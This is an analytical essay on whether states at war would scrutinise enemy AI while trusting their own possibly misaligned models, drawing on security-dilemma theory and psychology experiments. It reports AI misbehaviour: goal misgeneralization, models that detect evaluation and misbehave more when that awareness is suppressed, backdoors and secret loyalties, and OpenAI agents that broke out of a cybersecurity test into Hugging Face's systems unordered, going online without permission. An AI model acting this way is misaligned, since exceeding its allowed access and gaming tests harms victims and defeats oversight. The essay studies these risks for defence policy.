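# Whether wartime vigilance would target the enemy's AI rather than one's own

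## The question and the distinctions it needs

Armed forces now use AI models to sort intelligence, plan operations and probe computer networks. These models can go wrong in ways their owners do not notice. A country at war has more reason than usual to look for threats, but less time to look everywhere. The question is whether it would focus on the enemy's AI and go on trusting its own, even if its own had come to pursue goals that nobody gave it.

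Some months into a war, an analyst in a defence ministry might receive two reports on the same morning. An intercepted message suggests that the enemy's planning model has begun to recommend strikes that enemy staff officers cannot explain. A major at a home headquarters writes that the ministry's own planning model has begun to do the same. The evidence in both reports is equally thin. Which would she investigate first, and how much more evidence would she need before calling either model a threat?

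Most of the pressures on her push her towards investigating the intercept. A whole section of the ministry studies the enemy, and a false alarm there wastes only a few days' work. It isn't obvious who should handle the major's report, and following it up may mean switching off a tool that commanders use every day, on one officer's word and despite the tool's record of good results. Some of this is reasonable, because that record is evidence in the tool's favour and the enemy is trying to do harm.

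But the ministry can examine its own model's logs, training data and weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), and it usually can't examine the enemy's. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. So the analyst has a better chance of finding out whether the report about the ministry's own model is true, even though she is more likely to set that report aside.

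### How a system comes to pursue the wrong goal

The major may have come across misalignment, in which an AI system pursues objectives other than those its developers or operators intended, with no enemy involved. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) give the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an AI agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a figure starts at the left of the screen and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin lay at the far right, and the agent became good at getting there. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end, because it had learned to go right.

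The designers had set the right reward, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned identical scores in every training level, so the scores favoured neither. In the formal definition, R is the reward the designers set, and R′ is a different reward that fits the agent's behaviour in a new setting. Two conditions must hold in that setting: the agent scores badly on R, and its path looks more like the pursuit of a goal than like the output of a system with no goal. The second condition separates misalignment from simple breakdown, in which the agent would fall into pits and anyone watching would see the failure.

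Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, later found signs that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. They let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking helped overall, but when the method relied on the agent's internal state, the request came only after the mistake. A warning that depends on the faulty system may therefore come late, which is a reason to want an independent check, one that relies on neither the instrument nor the people responsible for it.

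In the game, the failure is easy to correct. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the result by placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Both groups knew they had to vary the coin's position, but a defence ministry does not know in advance which regularities in its model's training will fail to hold in a war.

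*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, raises roughly this concern. In it, Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu retell the coin story for a defence readership. A system with the wrong goal passes every test in which that goal happens to produce the right behaviour. The error shows only when conditions change, which may not happen until the system is in use. They think this is likely to happen in conflict, which brings friction, deception, rapid change and an adversary actively trying to disrupt the system. They also point out that more capability helps a system that is merely unreliable, but can make matters worse if a targeting system has learned to look for the wrong targets, because it gets better at finding them.

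Large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, are also harder to test because they may detect that they are being tested, which the coin agent was too simple to do. They learn from vast amounts of human writing, some of it about AI tests. On some misalignment tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, against less than 10% for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more, so a clean test result is weaker evidence of good behavior than it appears.

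It is uncertain how much of this carries over to a wartime headquarters. CNAS conceded in March 2026 that misbehaviour had so far been more severe in experiments than in real use, and that researchers had done little work on whether military settings affect it.

### Three suspicions

An analyst who says she is worried about "the AI" could mean any of three things. She may think the enemy's AI is dangerous, either because it serves the enemy well or because the enemy has lost control of it. She may think the enemy has compromised her own side's AI. Or she may think her own side's AI is misaligned for reasons unrelated to the enemy.

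The second is the fear of compromise, that an adversary has altered, penetrated or read a system the home side relies on. In *AI Integrity* (2026), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), another think tank, describes two ways of altering a model. A backdoor makes the model misbehave when it meets a trigger phrase, for example by writing insecure code, and IAPS considers basic backdoors already feasible. A model with a secret loyalty needs no trigger and works for the attacker wherever it can. IAPS judged that current models were not yet capable enough for sophisticated secret loyalties. But according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train proof-of-concept versions that auditors fail to detect if they see only the model's answers.

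CNAS says that a compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, and that many of the same tools can detect both. The causes differ, because misalignment can arise from ordinary training without an adversary. It may also get worse as models become more capable. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* treats compromise, bad data and misalignment as separate faults, any of which can directly influence a decision to use force even where a human remains formally in charge.

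This overlap only partly helps the analyst. If she fears enemy tampering and has her staff watch how the model behaves under many conditions, they may find misalignment by accident. But much security work involves looking for a culprit. Staff check that the model's files match what the developer delivered, that the supplier has no foreign ties, and that no unauthorised person has touched the weights. A misaligned model passes all of these checks, and staff who find no intruder may then stop investigating.

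It is also unclear who would be responsible for dealing with a misaligned model. American agencies already run programmes against insiders who harm national security "wittingly or unwittingly", a standard that requires no malice and would fit such a model well. But Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, found that most of the underlying rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so the programmes may not cover AI models, even though models now run on the Pentagon's classified networks. They want agencies to test models adversarially in the setting where they will work, monitor them continuously, and restrict them so that a misaligned model that goes undetected can do no harm. Most of them work at Apollo Research, whose business is studying this kind of misbehaviour, and they accept that what a model does in a contrived test may not recur in use, but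 the gap in the rules exists whether or not it does.

An incident in July 2026 suggests how these suspicions work in practice, though it involved two companies and no war. On July 16 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) refers throughout to an "attacker". The company did not know which model the attacker had used, but supposed it was either a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or one that anybody can download and run. It reported the break-in to law enforcement. Five days after the announcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. They had broken out during a cybersecurity test to get the answers. No human had directed them to do so, and CNAS's *Washington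 Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) treats the episode as a clear case of misalignment.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, which responders traced to OpenAI's own agents. The agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. A month earlier, an internal team had noticed the message board and had also seen agents going onto the internet without permission. Yet on the evidence available in July, CNAS thought that OpenAI had not known of the break-in until Hugging Face described it in public. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI later concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

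This is easy to overstate, because Hugging Face was right that the intruder came from outside, and a hostile human was a sensible first guess. OpenAI's staff were running a test of hacking ability, where odd network activity is less alarming than it would be elsewhere, and the June alert looks plainer in hindsight. Still, the two companies applied very different thresholds, meaning the amount of evidence they required before calling something a threat. Hugging Face called in the police over an unknown agent, while OpenAI knew whose agents had set off the alarm and let them continue.

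The case also shows that vigilance toward one's own AI can fail without a war, since OpenAI's staff had no enemy to distract them. A war would add an obvious suspect. If the two companies had belonged to hostile states, the victim's government would have had five days to blame the other state for an attack that nobody had ordered.

### How much vigilance, and where it points

Wartime vigilance has a direction as well as a level, though people often speak only of the level rising. It can be outward, meaning suspicion of the enemy's intentions and systems, or inward, meaning suspicion of one's own people, suppliers or instruments. An instrument here is anything a side relies on to see, decide or fight.

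Invented numbers show why the distinction matters. Suppose a security service has 100 investigators. Eighty study the enemy's systems, 15 look for enemy tampering with home systems, and 5 check whether home models do what their operators intended. War triples the staff to 300, and the new split is 250, 45 and 5. Overall vigilance and the inward search for tampering have both tripled, but the work on misalignment has not grown, and its share of the staff has fallen from 5% to under 2%. If the armed forces have also doubled the number of models in use, each model gets half as much checking for misalignment as it did in peacetime.

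A country can therefore be vigilant inwardly in the ordinary sense, hunting spies and vetting suppliers, without anyone asking whether a model from a loyal supplier that no one has tampered with is pursuing the right goal. Vigilance also depends on how much evidence investigators require, not only on how many of them there are. The same investigator may act on a rumour about the enemy's model but want proof before acting on a suspicion about her own side's.

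The claim to test is that war, or rivalry close to war, makes people more suspicious of the enemy's AI and of enemy tampering, while they still demand much stronger evidence before suspecting their own AI of misalignment. Misalignment in their own AI would then last longer than it would have in peacetime. A weaker version is only that war does nothing to correct people's existing neglect of misalignment in their own AI. The reasons for expecting either come mainly from the spiral model, Robert Jervis's account of how states that seek only security come to see each other as aggressors, and from research on enemy images, the fixed pictures of a hostile and calculating adversary that shape how people interpret new information.

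A case would support the claim if one side had good reasons to doubt one of its own instruments but explained those reasons away by blaming spies or the men using it, while acting on weaker evidence about the enemy. The support would be stronger if the correction came from someone other than the people responsible for the instrument.

Any case in which rivalry led a side to look for and fix faults in its own instruments that no enemy had caused would count against the claim. Such cases are quite possible, since war also makes a faulty instrument more harmful to its owner. Checks that look only for enemy tampering are mixed evidence, because they show that a country at war does not simply trust what it owns, but they leave misalignment unaddressed. If people overlook faults that no enemy caused just as much in peacetime, and there is some evidence of this in the OpenAI case, then war is not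 the cause and only the weaker version of the claim could still be true.

The historical evidence is also limited, because a cipher or a torpedo has no objectives and so cannot be misaligned in the way a model can. But its history can show how long people at war keep trusting an instrument after the evidence suggests it is unreliable, and what finally makes them test it.

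## Why theory expects suspicion to point at the enemy

During the Cold War, scholars of international relations worked out most of the reasons for expecting vigilance to be directed at the enemy. They wanted to explain how two governments that both preferred peace could come to treat each other as aggressors. They covered in some detail how officials judge a rival, but wrote much less about how officials judge their own equipment. Applying their work to AI therefore requires additional steps, which are the most doubtful part of the argument.

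### How a spiral forms

A spiral begins when a state feels unsafe and arms itself. As Jervis observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), a householder can bar the windows without alarming the neighbours, but a state often can't make itself safer without making others less safe. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, and the Germans knew their trade and colonies would be vulnerable in any quarrel with Britain.

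Next, the state assumes its peaceful aims are obvious. Jervis (1968) proposed in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that governments which are not hiding their intentions tend to assume that others see those intentions accurately. Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. On this view, Germany had nothing comparable to fear. Sanderson, a retired Foreign Office official, disagreed, though few of his countrymen could see Britain as he did. He wrote that to a foreigner reading the British press, the Empire must look like a giant sprawled across the globe that screamed whenever anyone came near.

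A state that thinks its rival has nothing to fear must find another explanation for the rival's new warships. Jervis thought that people tend to credit their own influence when a rival does what they want, and to blame the rival's motives when it doesn't. They seldom consider that the rival may be reacting to them. So when the rival arms in response, the state sees hostility and arms further, and the rival reasons the same way about the state. This thinking can narrow the options a state considers. A British army memorandum of 1903 compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built a railway to Seistan, near the Persian-Afghan border, but never mentioned that neither might build one.

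Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, present the core of this as a game. Each of two states is either normal, meaning that it would rather have peace, or bad, meaning that it turns hostile whatever the other does. A normal state receives 1 if both hold back and 0 if both turn hostile. It receives g, which is less than 1, if it turns hostile while the other holds back, and −l if it holds back while the other turns hostile. Let μ be the probability it assigns to the other state being bad. Even if it expects every normal rival to hold back, holding back is its better choice only when

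(1 − μ) − μl ≥ (1 − μ)g, which rearranges to μ ≤ (1 − g) / (1 − g + l).

Suppose that g is 0.5 and l is 2. The cut-off is then 0.2, so both states turn hostile if each thinks there is a 25% chance that the other is bad. If that estimate is accurate, the chance that both are normal is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, so more than half of these conflicts would be between states that both wanted peace.

The cut-off is low because being caught off guard is harmful, not because anyone in this game reasons badly. If l rises to 4.5, the cut-off falls to 0.1. Jervis made the same point by comparing Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. As an island, Britain could wait until an adversary had shown what it wanted, but Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not. A country at war is usually closer to Austria's position, so a low cut-off for suspecting the enemy may be sensible.

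It is unclear how often real conflicts follow this pattern. The political scientist Andrew Kydd concluded from a one-round model that spirals between states seeking only security are probably a small share of conflicts. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that when the game repeats, such conflicts can be fairly common even if the two sides hardly ever misread each other.

### Rivals look more organised than they are

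Jervis also proposed that governments see a rival's behaviour as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than it is. They know how much of their own policy comes from bargaining, muddle and people ignoring instructions. But they see only the results of a rival's policy, and it is simpler to suppose that somebody planned them. When a rival's act harms them, they also tend to think the harm was intended.

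His example is a dispute between Washington and Berlin over Samoa in the late 1880s. Both governments were trying to settle it, but their agents on the islands kept provoking each other. Each government assumed that its own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy, so each saw hostility in a government that was trying to be friendly. This is the closest Jervis's list comes to the question about AI, because the officials both trusted their own agents too much and didn't consider that the other side's agents might be out of control.

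Jervis called these ideas hypotheses and supported them with examples rather than by counting cases. He wrote only that there "seem to be more cases" of leaders imagining hostile plans than of leaders overlooking real ones. Other scholars, some writing before him, have tested similar ideas more systematically.

### Evidence from speeches and experiments

In one of the earliest studies, *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), the political scientist Ole Holsti analysed 434 public statements by John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State from 1953 to 1959. He extracted 3,584 assertions about the Soviet Union and scored them on four scales: the hostility of its policy, its strength, the success of its policies, and how good or bad it was overall. When Dulles described Soviet policy as less hostile, he also tended to describe the Soviet Union as weaker and less successful, but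 his overall judgment of it hardly changed. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles said he would rather have those men on guard duty than making atomic bombs.

Dulles could read a threatening Soviet act as proof of bad intentions and a conciliatory one as proof of weakness, so there was probably nothing Moscow could have done to improve his opinion. His opinion may still have been right. Public statements also serve political purposes, and Dulles may have been more flexible in private.

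The psychologist Stuart Oskamp also looked for the same habit in ordinary people in *Attitudes Toward U.S. and Russian Actions* (1965). He gave American students descriptions of things that both superpowers had done, naming the United States as the actor in some versions and the Soviet Union in others. The students judged the same actions more favourably when they thought their own country had carried them out. Jervis fairly objected that results of this kind don't necessarily show a double standard, because it is logical to be more suspicious of a state's actions if one has reason to believe that the state is aggressive.

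Schafer's (1997) experiment in *Images and policy preferences* partly avoids this problem because he controlled what his subjects believed. He placed them in a simulated international conflict and varied whether they thought past relations with the opponent had been hostile. Those who thought so viewed the opponent more negatively and chose more confrontational policies. Cultural difference also worsened attitudes, but it led to harsher policies only when the relationship was already hostile.

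The experiments closest to the present rivalry are by Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek, who surveyed people in China and the United States in 2016. Abbe (2026) describes them in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a US Army War College monograph. Respondents considered one confrontation set in the South China Sea and another in Hawaii. In both countries they attributed their own side's actions to defensive motives and the other side's to offensive ones, as the spiral model predicts. Chinese respondents viewed American intentions far more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese ones.

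The researchers then asked some respondents to first consider the other side's perspective, a remedy people often recommend. Americans who did so became more willing to reciprocate a conciliatory step. Chinese respondents became more inclined to escalate, because they took the American step as a sign of weakness, much as Dulles had with Soviet concessions. Abbe cautions that American opinion of China has hardened since then. The share of Americans who called China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024, so a new survey might find Americans reacting more as the Chinese did.

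Other attempts to weaken this way of thinking have done no better. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, surveyed both publics in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded people of things that should in theory make a rival less frightening, such as trade ties, nuclear deterrence and the other side's own fear. None of these reminders easily made people feel less threatened.

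Officials, not members of the public, run wars, but their training and colleagues may do less to correct their errors than one would hope. In *Research*, Kertzer summarises his analysis of 162 pairs of experimental results, each comparing political elites with the public, and concludes that political scientists exaggerate the gap between the two. In three large experiments on group decisions, he and other colleagues found that groups, with or without a leader, were as prone as individuals to the biases tested, which included the tendency to see other people's acts as deliberate. In a separate experiment, groups made higher initial estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and then revised them less when new information arrived. A committee in a defence ministry may therefore be slower than a lone analyst to give up its first impression.

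### The inference to AI

None of these studies asked people about an enemy's AI or their own. To get from them to the claim about AI, one has to argue roughly as follows:

1. In or near war, officials expect hostility from the enemy and interpret unclear evidence about it accordingly.
2. They treat the enemy's AI as part of the enemy, so whatever it does looks like something the enemy's leaders wanted.
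3. They are confident of their own country's aims, and this confidence carries over to the AI that serves those aims.
4. The attention they give to the enemy comes partly at the expense of attention to their own systems.
5. They will therefore act on weaker evidence against the enemy's AI than against their own, and misalignment at home will last longer than it would have in peacetime.

The first two premises alone also imply that if an enemy AI attacked something against its owner's wishes, the victim would probably think the owner had ordered the attack.

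The evidence for the first premise is good, but it doesn't show whether the officials are mistaken. The rival deterrence model assumes an aggressor looking for weakness. Each concession encourages the aggressor to ask for more, so the danger is seeming unwilling to fight. A defender who attributes the aggressor's moves to fear will respond too late. Europe in the 1930s is the standard example. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) writes that the usual prescription for a greedy state is to deter it, while an insecure state presents the security dilemma, which has no such simple answer.

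Jervis never committed himself to the view that rivals are usually harmless. In 1968 he complained that writers who explained the Cold War as a spiral had assumed, with little evidence, that the Soviet Union wanted only to keep what it had. He thought they and the believers in deterrence disagreed mainly about Soviet intentions. He also pointed out that Winston Churchill and Neville Chamberlain had both fitted each ambiguous Nazi action into their existing beliefs, and that Churchill's happened to be right. According to Gavin's *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Jervis later argued that the security dilemma had not caused the Cold War at all.

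In both models, a country in a serious conflict ends up watching its enemy closely, by mistake in one and with good reason in the other. The argument about AI therefore depends less than one might expect on which model is right, though that does affect whether neglecting home systems would be a mistake. If the enemy really is about to attack, a ministry that puts most of its investigators onto the enemy may be making a reasonable choice, even if a misaligned AI at home goes unnoticed for longer.

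### Would an accident look like an attack?

The second premise, that officials would treat the enemy's AI as part of the enemy, follows fairly naturally from the Samoa example. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give a similar example from ancient Greece, in which Sparta misreads Athens because a junior Athenian commander or an ally of Athens acted more aggressively than Athens's leaders wanted. An AI agent could cause the same kind of misreading.

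The size of the error depends on how often people think such accidents happen. Suppose that before a crisis an analyst gives a 10% chance that the enemy means to attack, in which case it certainly will. If the enemy doesn't mean to attack, there is still a 20% chance that one of its AI systems will malfunction and do something that looks like an attack. When the analyst sees an apparent attack, the probability that it was intended should rise to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or about 36%. But if she believes the enemy controls its systems so well that the chance of such an accident is only 1%, she will put the probability at about 92%.

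Officials may make more allowance for accidents than this. Jervis distinguished between lacking a concept, having it but doubting that it describes anything real, and having it but not thinking that it applies to the case at hand. He expected the last error to be the easiest to correct. In an experiment he cites, people looked briefly at playing cards with the colours reversed, such as a red spade, and at first often took them for normal cards. Once they had recognised one trick card, they spotted others much faster. Officials who remember that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems without orders in July 2026 might likewise think of an accident sooner than officials would have a year earlier.

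The Dulles study also suggests a limit, which applies to malfunctions that hurt the enemy. Someone who holds an enemy image can read the enemy's acts as malice or as weakness, depending on the act. If an enemy's targeting model fired on the enemy's own troops, observers would presumably call it incompetence, and they might be pleased.

Misreading an accident does not always make matters worse, either. In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis writes that the US Navy harassed Soviet submarines without authorisation during the Cuban missile crisis, and that this probably helped convince Soviet leaders that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue. An unauthorised act by an AI system could conceivably frighten an enemy into caution in the same way, though it would be foolish to count on that.

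### Does confidence in one's aims extend to one's machines?

The third premise is the weakest. The spiral model is about states' intentions, and officials know their own intentions directly. They have no such knowledge of an AI model's objectives. A government that thinks its intentions are obvious does not necessarily think its equipment works. An official may be certain that her country seeks only to defend itself and still consider its planning software unreliable.

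Jervis's historical examples give the premise some support. In Samoa, both governments assumed that their agents were following orders. In the first eighteen months of the Second World War, Germany and to a lesser extent Britain wanted to limit the targets they bombed. This failed partly because neither air force could bomb as accurately as it believed, so neither government realised what its bombs were doing. Both thought that their restraint, and the reasons for any exceptions, were as clear to the other side as to themselves. Each government's confidence in its own air force, without any enemy interference, helped to keep it from seeing how it looked to the other side.

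There may also be a psychological reason for this. Abbe describes a study in which American adults said what they would prefer to do about military activity in the South China Sea and what they thought Chinese citizens would prefer. Those who felt similar to Chinese people assumed that the Chinese shared their own preference for de-escalation, while those who felt different relied on stereotypes of the Chinese as competitive and seeking dominance. A language model that a ministry uses every day writes in the staff's own language and style, so the staff may come to assume that it shares their goals. They would be less likely to assume this of a foreign model they know only from intelligence reports. The study didn't test how people judge machines, so this is only a plausible guess.

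Organisations also have ordinary reasons to trust what they own. Jervis warned against letting an agency's identity become tied to a particular theory. His example was the US Forest Service, which came to see preventing every forest fire as its special skill and did worse at its original job of promoting the best use of the land. An office that owes its budget to a planning model could become similarly attached to it. But this could also happen in peacetime, so it would support only the weaker version of the claim, that war does nothing to correct an existing neglect.

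The arithmetic of the spiral game is even a reason for more suspicion at home. The cut-off was low because mistakenly believing the other side was safe would do great harm. If a misaligned model could lose a battle or start a war, its owner has the same reason to act on a modest suspicion of it. The two cases are not quite equal, because an owner who switches off the model also loses a useful tool. Still, a government that applied the reasoning consistently would at least want its own models tested, since it would lose far less by testing them than by giving them up.

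### The enemy within

The last step in the argument is that attention to the enemy leaves less for one's own side. Jervis noted that people interpret new information in light of whatever is on their minds, so a dark street looks different after a spy film. Training has a more lasting effect. In one experiment he cites, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did. A wartime ministry is full of people whose training and daily work concern the enemy, and few will have spent years learning how a model can come to pursue the wrong goal.

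But people can be preoccupied with an enemy and still look for it at home. On November 27, 1941, Washington told General Walter Short, the army commander in Hawaii, to expect hostile action at any moment. Washington meant an attack from outside, but Short's command regarded sabotage as the main danger, and he took the warning to mean that. Ten days later the Japanese attacked Pearl Harbor from the air. Short was highly vigilant, but he was watching for a threat from within, contrary to what the argument about AI would lead one to expect.

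The sociologist Georg Simmel argued in the early twentieth century that conflict with outsiders unites a group and makes it less tolerant of differences among its members, because a group that is fighting needs to know who is on its side. Lewis Coser developed the idea in *The Functions of Social Conflict* (1956). He thought that small, tightly organised groups in a long struggle are especially hard on dissent, and that they may look for enemies, inside as well as outside, because the search helps hold them together. The enemies inside may be real or imaginary. A losing group has a further motive, since blaming traitors lets it avoid admitting that its opponent is stronger.

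If Simmel and Coser are right, the argument about AI is wrong to assume that a country must divide its suspicion between the enemy and itself, because war would increase suspicion of both. A government that suspects its own officials, demands proof of loyalty and punishes unexplained deviation might well treat AI systems the same way. It would record everything they did, restrict what they could access and require an explanation for any odd recommendation. These measures could catch a misaligned model whatever had caused the fault, so misalignment might even be discovered sooner in wartime than in peace.

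Coser's distinction between renegades and heretics helps show how far the objection reaches. A renegade joins the enemy, while a heretic stays and claims to serve the group's true aims but interprets them differently. Coser thought that groups in conflict often find heretics harder to forgive. A compromised model resembles a renegade, and a misaligned one is a little like a heretic, since it appears to serve its owner's aims while pursuing something else. But groups usually identify heretics by what they openly say, and they would have no such evidence against a model that gives acceptable answers while pursuing the wrong goal.

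The search for an inner enemy could also pick the wrong target. The major who reports that the ministry's planning model is behaving strangely is questioning a tool that commanders rely on during a war. A group that has become intolerant of dissent may find it easier to doubt her judgment or loyalty than the model. In that case, greater inward vigilance would protect the faulty model. Psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether people in a threatened group become better at noticing dangers among their own members.

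The political scientist Arthur Stein reviewed research from several disciplines in *Conflict and Cohesion* (1976) and concluded that outside conflict unites a group only under certain conditions. The group must already have some cohesion. The conflict must involve a real threat that affects all the members, and they must believe they can do something about it together. The group also needs leaders who can enforce unity, especially if some members don't feel threatened.

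These conditions make the prediction about AI less uniform than the numbered argument implies. A united country that is holding its own in a war that threatens everyone should become more cohesive, and its officials may be slow to question the systems they depend on. In a divided country, or one that is losing a war whose costs fall mainly on some of its people, people are more likely to turn on each other. Such a country would examine its own side more closely, but it might spend much of that effort looking for traitors and foreign suppliers and fail to check what goals its AI had learned.

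## Experiments on threat and misplaced trust

If danger makes people more observant in general, a country at war might become better at noticing a fault in one of its own models. It might also become quicker to excuse the fault. *Signal Detection on the Battlefield* (Becker, Mortensen and colleagues, 2011) found signs of both effects, although its subjects were judging human faces, not machines.

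### Angry faces after an imagined ambush

The researchers recruited 249 students, none of whom identified as Arab or Middle Eastern, and told them the task would simulate what American soldiers faced in Iraq. Each student first listened to one of three scenes and tried to feel the emotions it described. In the self-protection scene, the student walked into an ambush in a hostile foreign city. In the revenge scene, a foreign fighter had ambushed the student's friend and was now vulnerable. In the control scene, the student visited a foreign market where nothing threatening happened.

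A face then appeared on a screen. An E for "enemy" or an F for "friend" flashed over it for 10 to 50 milliseconds, and the student had 1.5 seconds to answer based only on the letter. Half the faces wore Arab headdress and half looked Western. Half were men, and half looked slightly angry. The researchers carefully explained that none of these features had anything to do with who was an enemy.

The faces still influenced the students. In the scores below, a positive number means they leaned towards answering "enemy", and a negative number means they leaned towards "friend".

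| Face | Control | Self-protection | Revenge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Angry Western men | 0.27 | −0.03 | 0.01 |
| Angry Arab men | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Neutral Western men | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.46 |
| Neutral Arab men | −0.07 | 0.07 | −0.02 |

Students in the control group tended to call angry men enemies whatever their ethnicity. After either threatening scene, that tendency remained for Arab men but vanished for Western men. Angry Western women followed the same pattern as Western men, scoring 0.10 in the control group and −0.07 and −0.12 after the threatening scenes. Becker and colleagues suggest that the students may have taken an angry Westerner to be angry at the outsiders. Similarly, if a planning model went wrong and began to recommend unusually harsh strikes, officers could assume it was being tough on the enemy.

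The result fits the claim about AI fairly well, since anger was a warning sign that counted against everyone in calm conditions but counted much less against the students' own side under threat. But the instructions asked for a score near zero, so the threatened students were treating angry Western men more fairly than the control group did. They also still noticed anger, since angry Western men scored 0.35 higher than neutral ones after the ambush scene. That gap was smaller than the control group's 0.66 but larger than the 0.24 gap for Arab men.

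The researchers also measured accuracy, meaning how well the students could tell the two letters apart regardless of which way they leaned. Students who had imagined an ambush were more accurate than the control group, catching more enemies and wrongly accusing fewer friends. Students who had imagined revenge were less accurate, though Becker and colleagues call this only a trend. So a ministry that fears an attack might examine all its evidence more carefully, including evidence about its own models. One set on retaliation might not, though most wars involve both motives.

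Becker and colleagues calculated their scores for each of 64 faces rather than for each student. This limits the results, because the tests are better evidence of whether the effects would recur with other faces than with other people.

### What a higher threshold costs

Leaning towards "friend" means setting a higher threshold of evidence for saying "enemy". Suppose investigators score every AI system for suspicious behaviour. Sound systems average 0 and faulty ones average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups overlap a good deal. If the investigators act on any score above 0.5, they catch about 69% of faulty systems and wrongly flag about 31% of sound ones.

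If they keep that threshold for the enemy's systems but wait for a score of 1.5 before acting against their own, they will catch only 31% of the faulty systems at home and flag 7% of the sound ones. With 100 faulty systems on each side, they will identify 69 of the enemy's and 31 of their own, even though the evidence about both sides is equally good and nobody has hidden or ignored any of it.

The higher threshold may be right. With these numbers, a score of x is e^(x − 0.5) times as likely to come from a faulty system as from a sound one, so the ratio is 1 at a score of 0.5 and about 2.7 at 1.5. If 0.5 is the correct threshold for the enemy's systems, then 1.5 is correct for home systems only if the investigators have good reason to want evidence about 2.7 times as strong. Loyalty to the system would not be a good reason, but they might have one if the odds of a fault are 2.7 times as high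 in the enemy's systems, or if a false alarm at home does 2.7 times as much harm relative to a missed fault.

Greater accuracy could make up for some of the loss. If fear made the investigators observant enough that faulty systems averaged 1.5, they would catch half of them with the home threshold of 1.5. If faulty systems averaged 2, they would catch 69%, as many as with the lower threshold before, and still flag only 7% of sound ones. So the two effects that Becker and colleagues found could cancel out. But their students had to look at every face, and greater accuracy would not help a ministry find faults in a home model that nobody has been assigned to examine.

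### Threat and the motives of each side

Threat might also make people think better of their own side, which would give them another reason to trust its machines. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, looked for this effect among American Democrats and Republicans, surveying 635 people in 2018 and another 641 in 2019. Participants answered 24 questions about how threatening they found the other party. Each participant also rated one party, either their own or the opposing one, on how far kindly feelings towards its own members motivated its part in the conflict, and how far hatred or disdain for its opponents did.

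People ascribed much kinder motives to their own party than to the other party. Those who felt more threatened thought worse of the other party's motives, but their view of their own party's motives was about the same. Hughes and Stewart subtracted each party's rating for hatred from its rating for kindness, both on scales from 1 to 7. For each additional standard deviation of threat, the other party's score was about 1.2 points lower in the first study and 0.9 points lower in the second. The score for people's own party differed by less than 0.05 points in both. When 500 of the participants answered again three months later, those who had originally felt more threatened still thought worse of the other party's motives.

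The researchers measured how threatened people felt but did not make anyone feel threatened, so cause and effect could be reversed. Someone who already believes that a party acts out of hatred will probably find it threatening. If the pattern does hold in war, it supports the weaker version of the claim, that war merely fails to correct an existing neglect of faults at home.

### Harsher on one's own

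Other experiments suggest the opposite. In what psychologists call the "black sheep effect", people tend to judge a misbehaving member of their own group more severely than an outsider who does the same thing. This resembles the old idea that groups in conflict look for enemies among their own members.

Cao, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Exemplary Self-Discipline, Leniency towards Others*, had Chinese students play a trust game. The students first estimated the number of dots in some pictures, and the researchers then told them that they belonged to a group of "overestimators". Each student played seven rounds with a computer program presented as a partner from either the same group or a group of "underestimators". In each round, the student could give the partner up to 100 tokens. The partner received triple that amount and either returned half of it or kept it all. It returned half in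 the first four rounds, kept everything in the next two, and then apologised.

In the first experiment, with 148 students, the apology worked better for outsiders. Students raised their average stake from 45 to 57 tokens when the partner was an outsider, but only from 46 to 48 when the partner was in their own group. In the second experiment, with 161 students, the researchers told some that they were cooperating with their partner and others that they were competing. Cooperating students forgave both kinds of partner. Competing students raised their stake from 31 to 50 tokens for outsiders, but their change from 45 to 40 for members of their own group was not significant.

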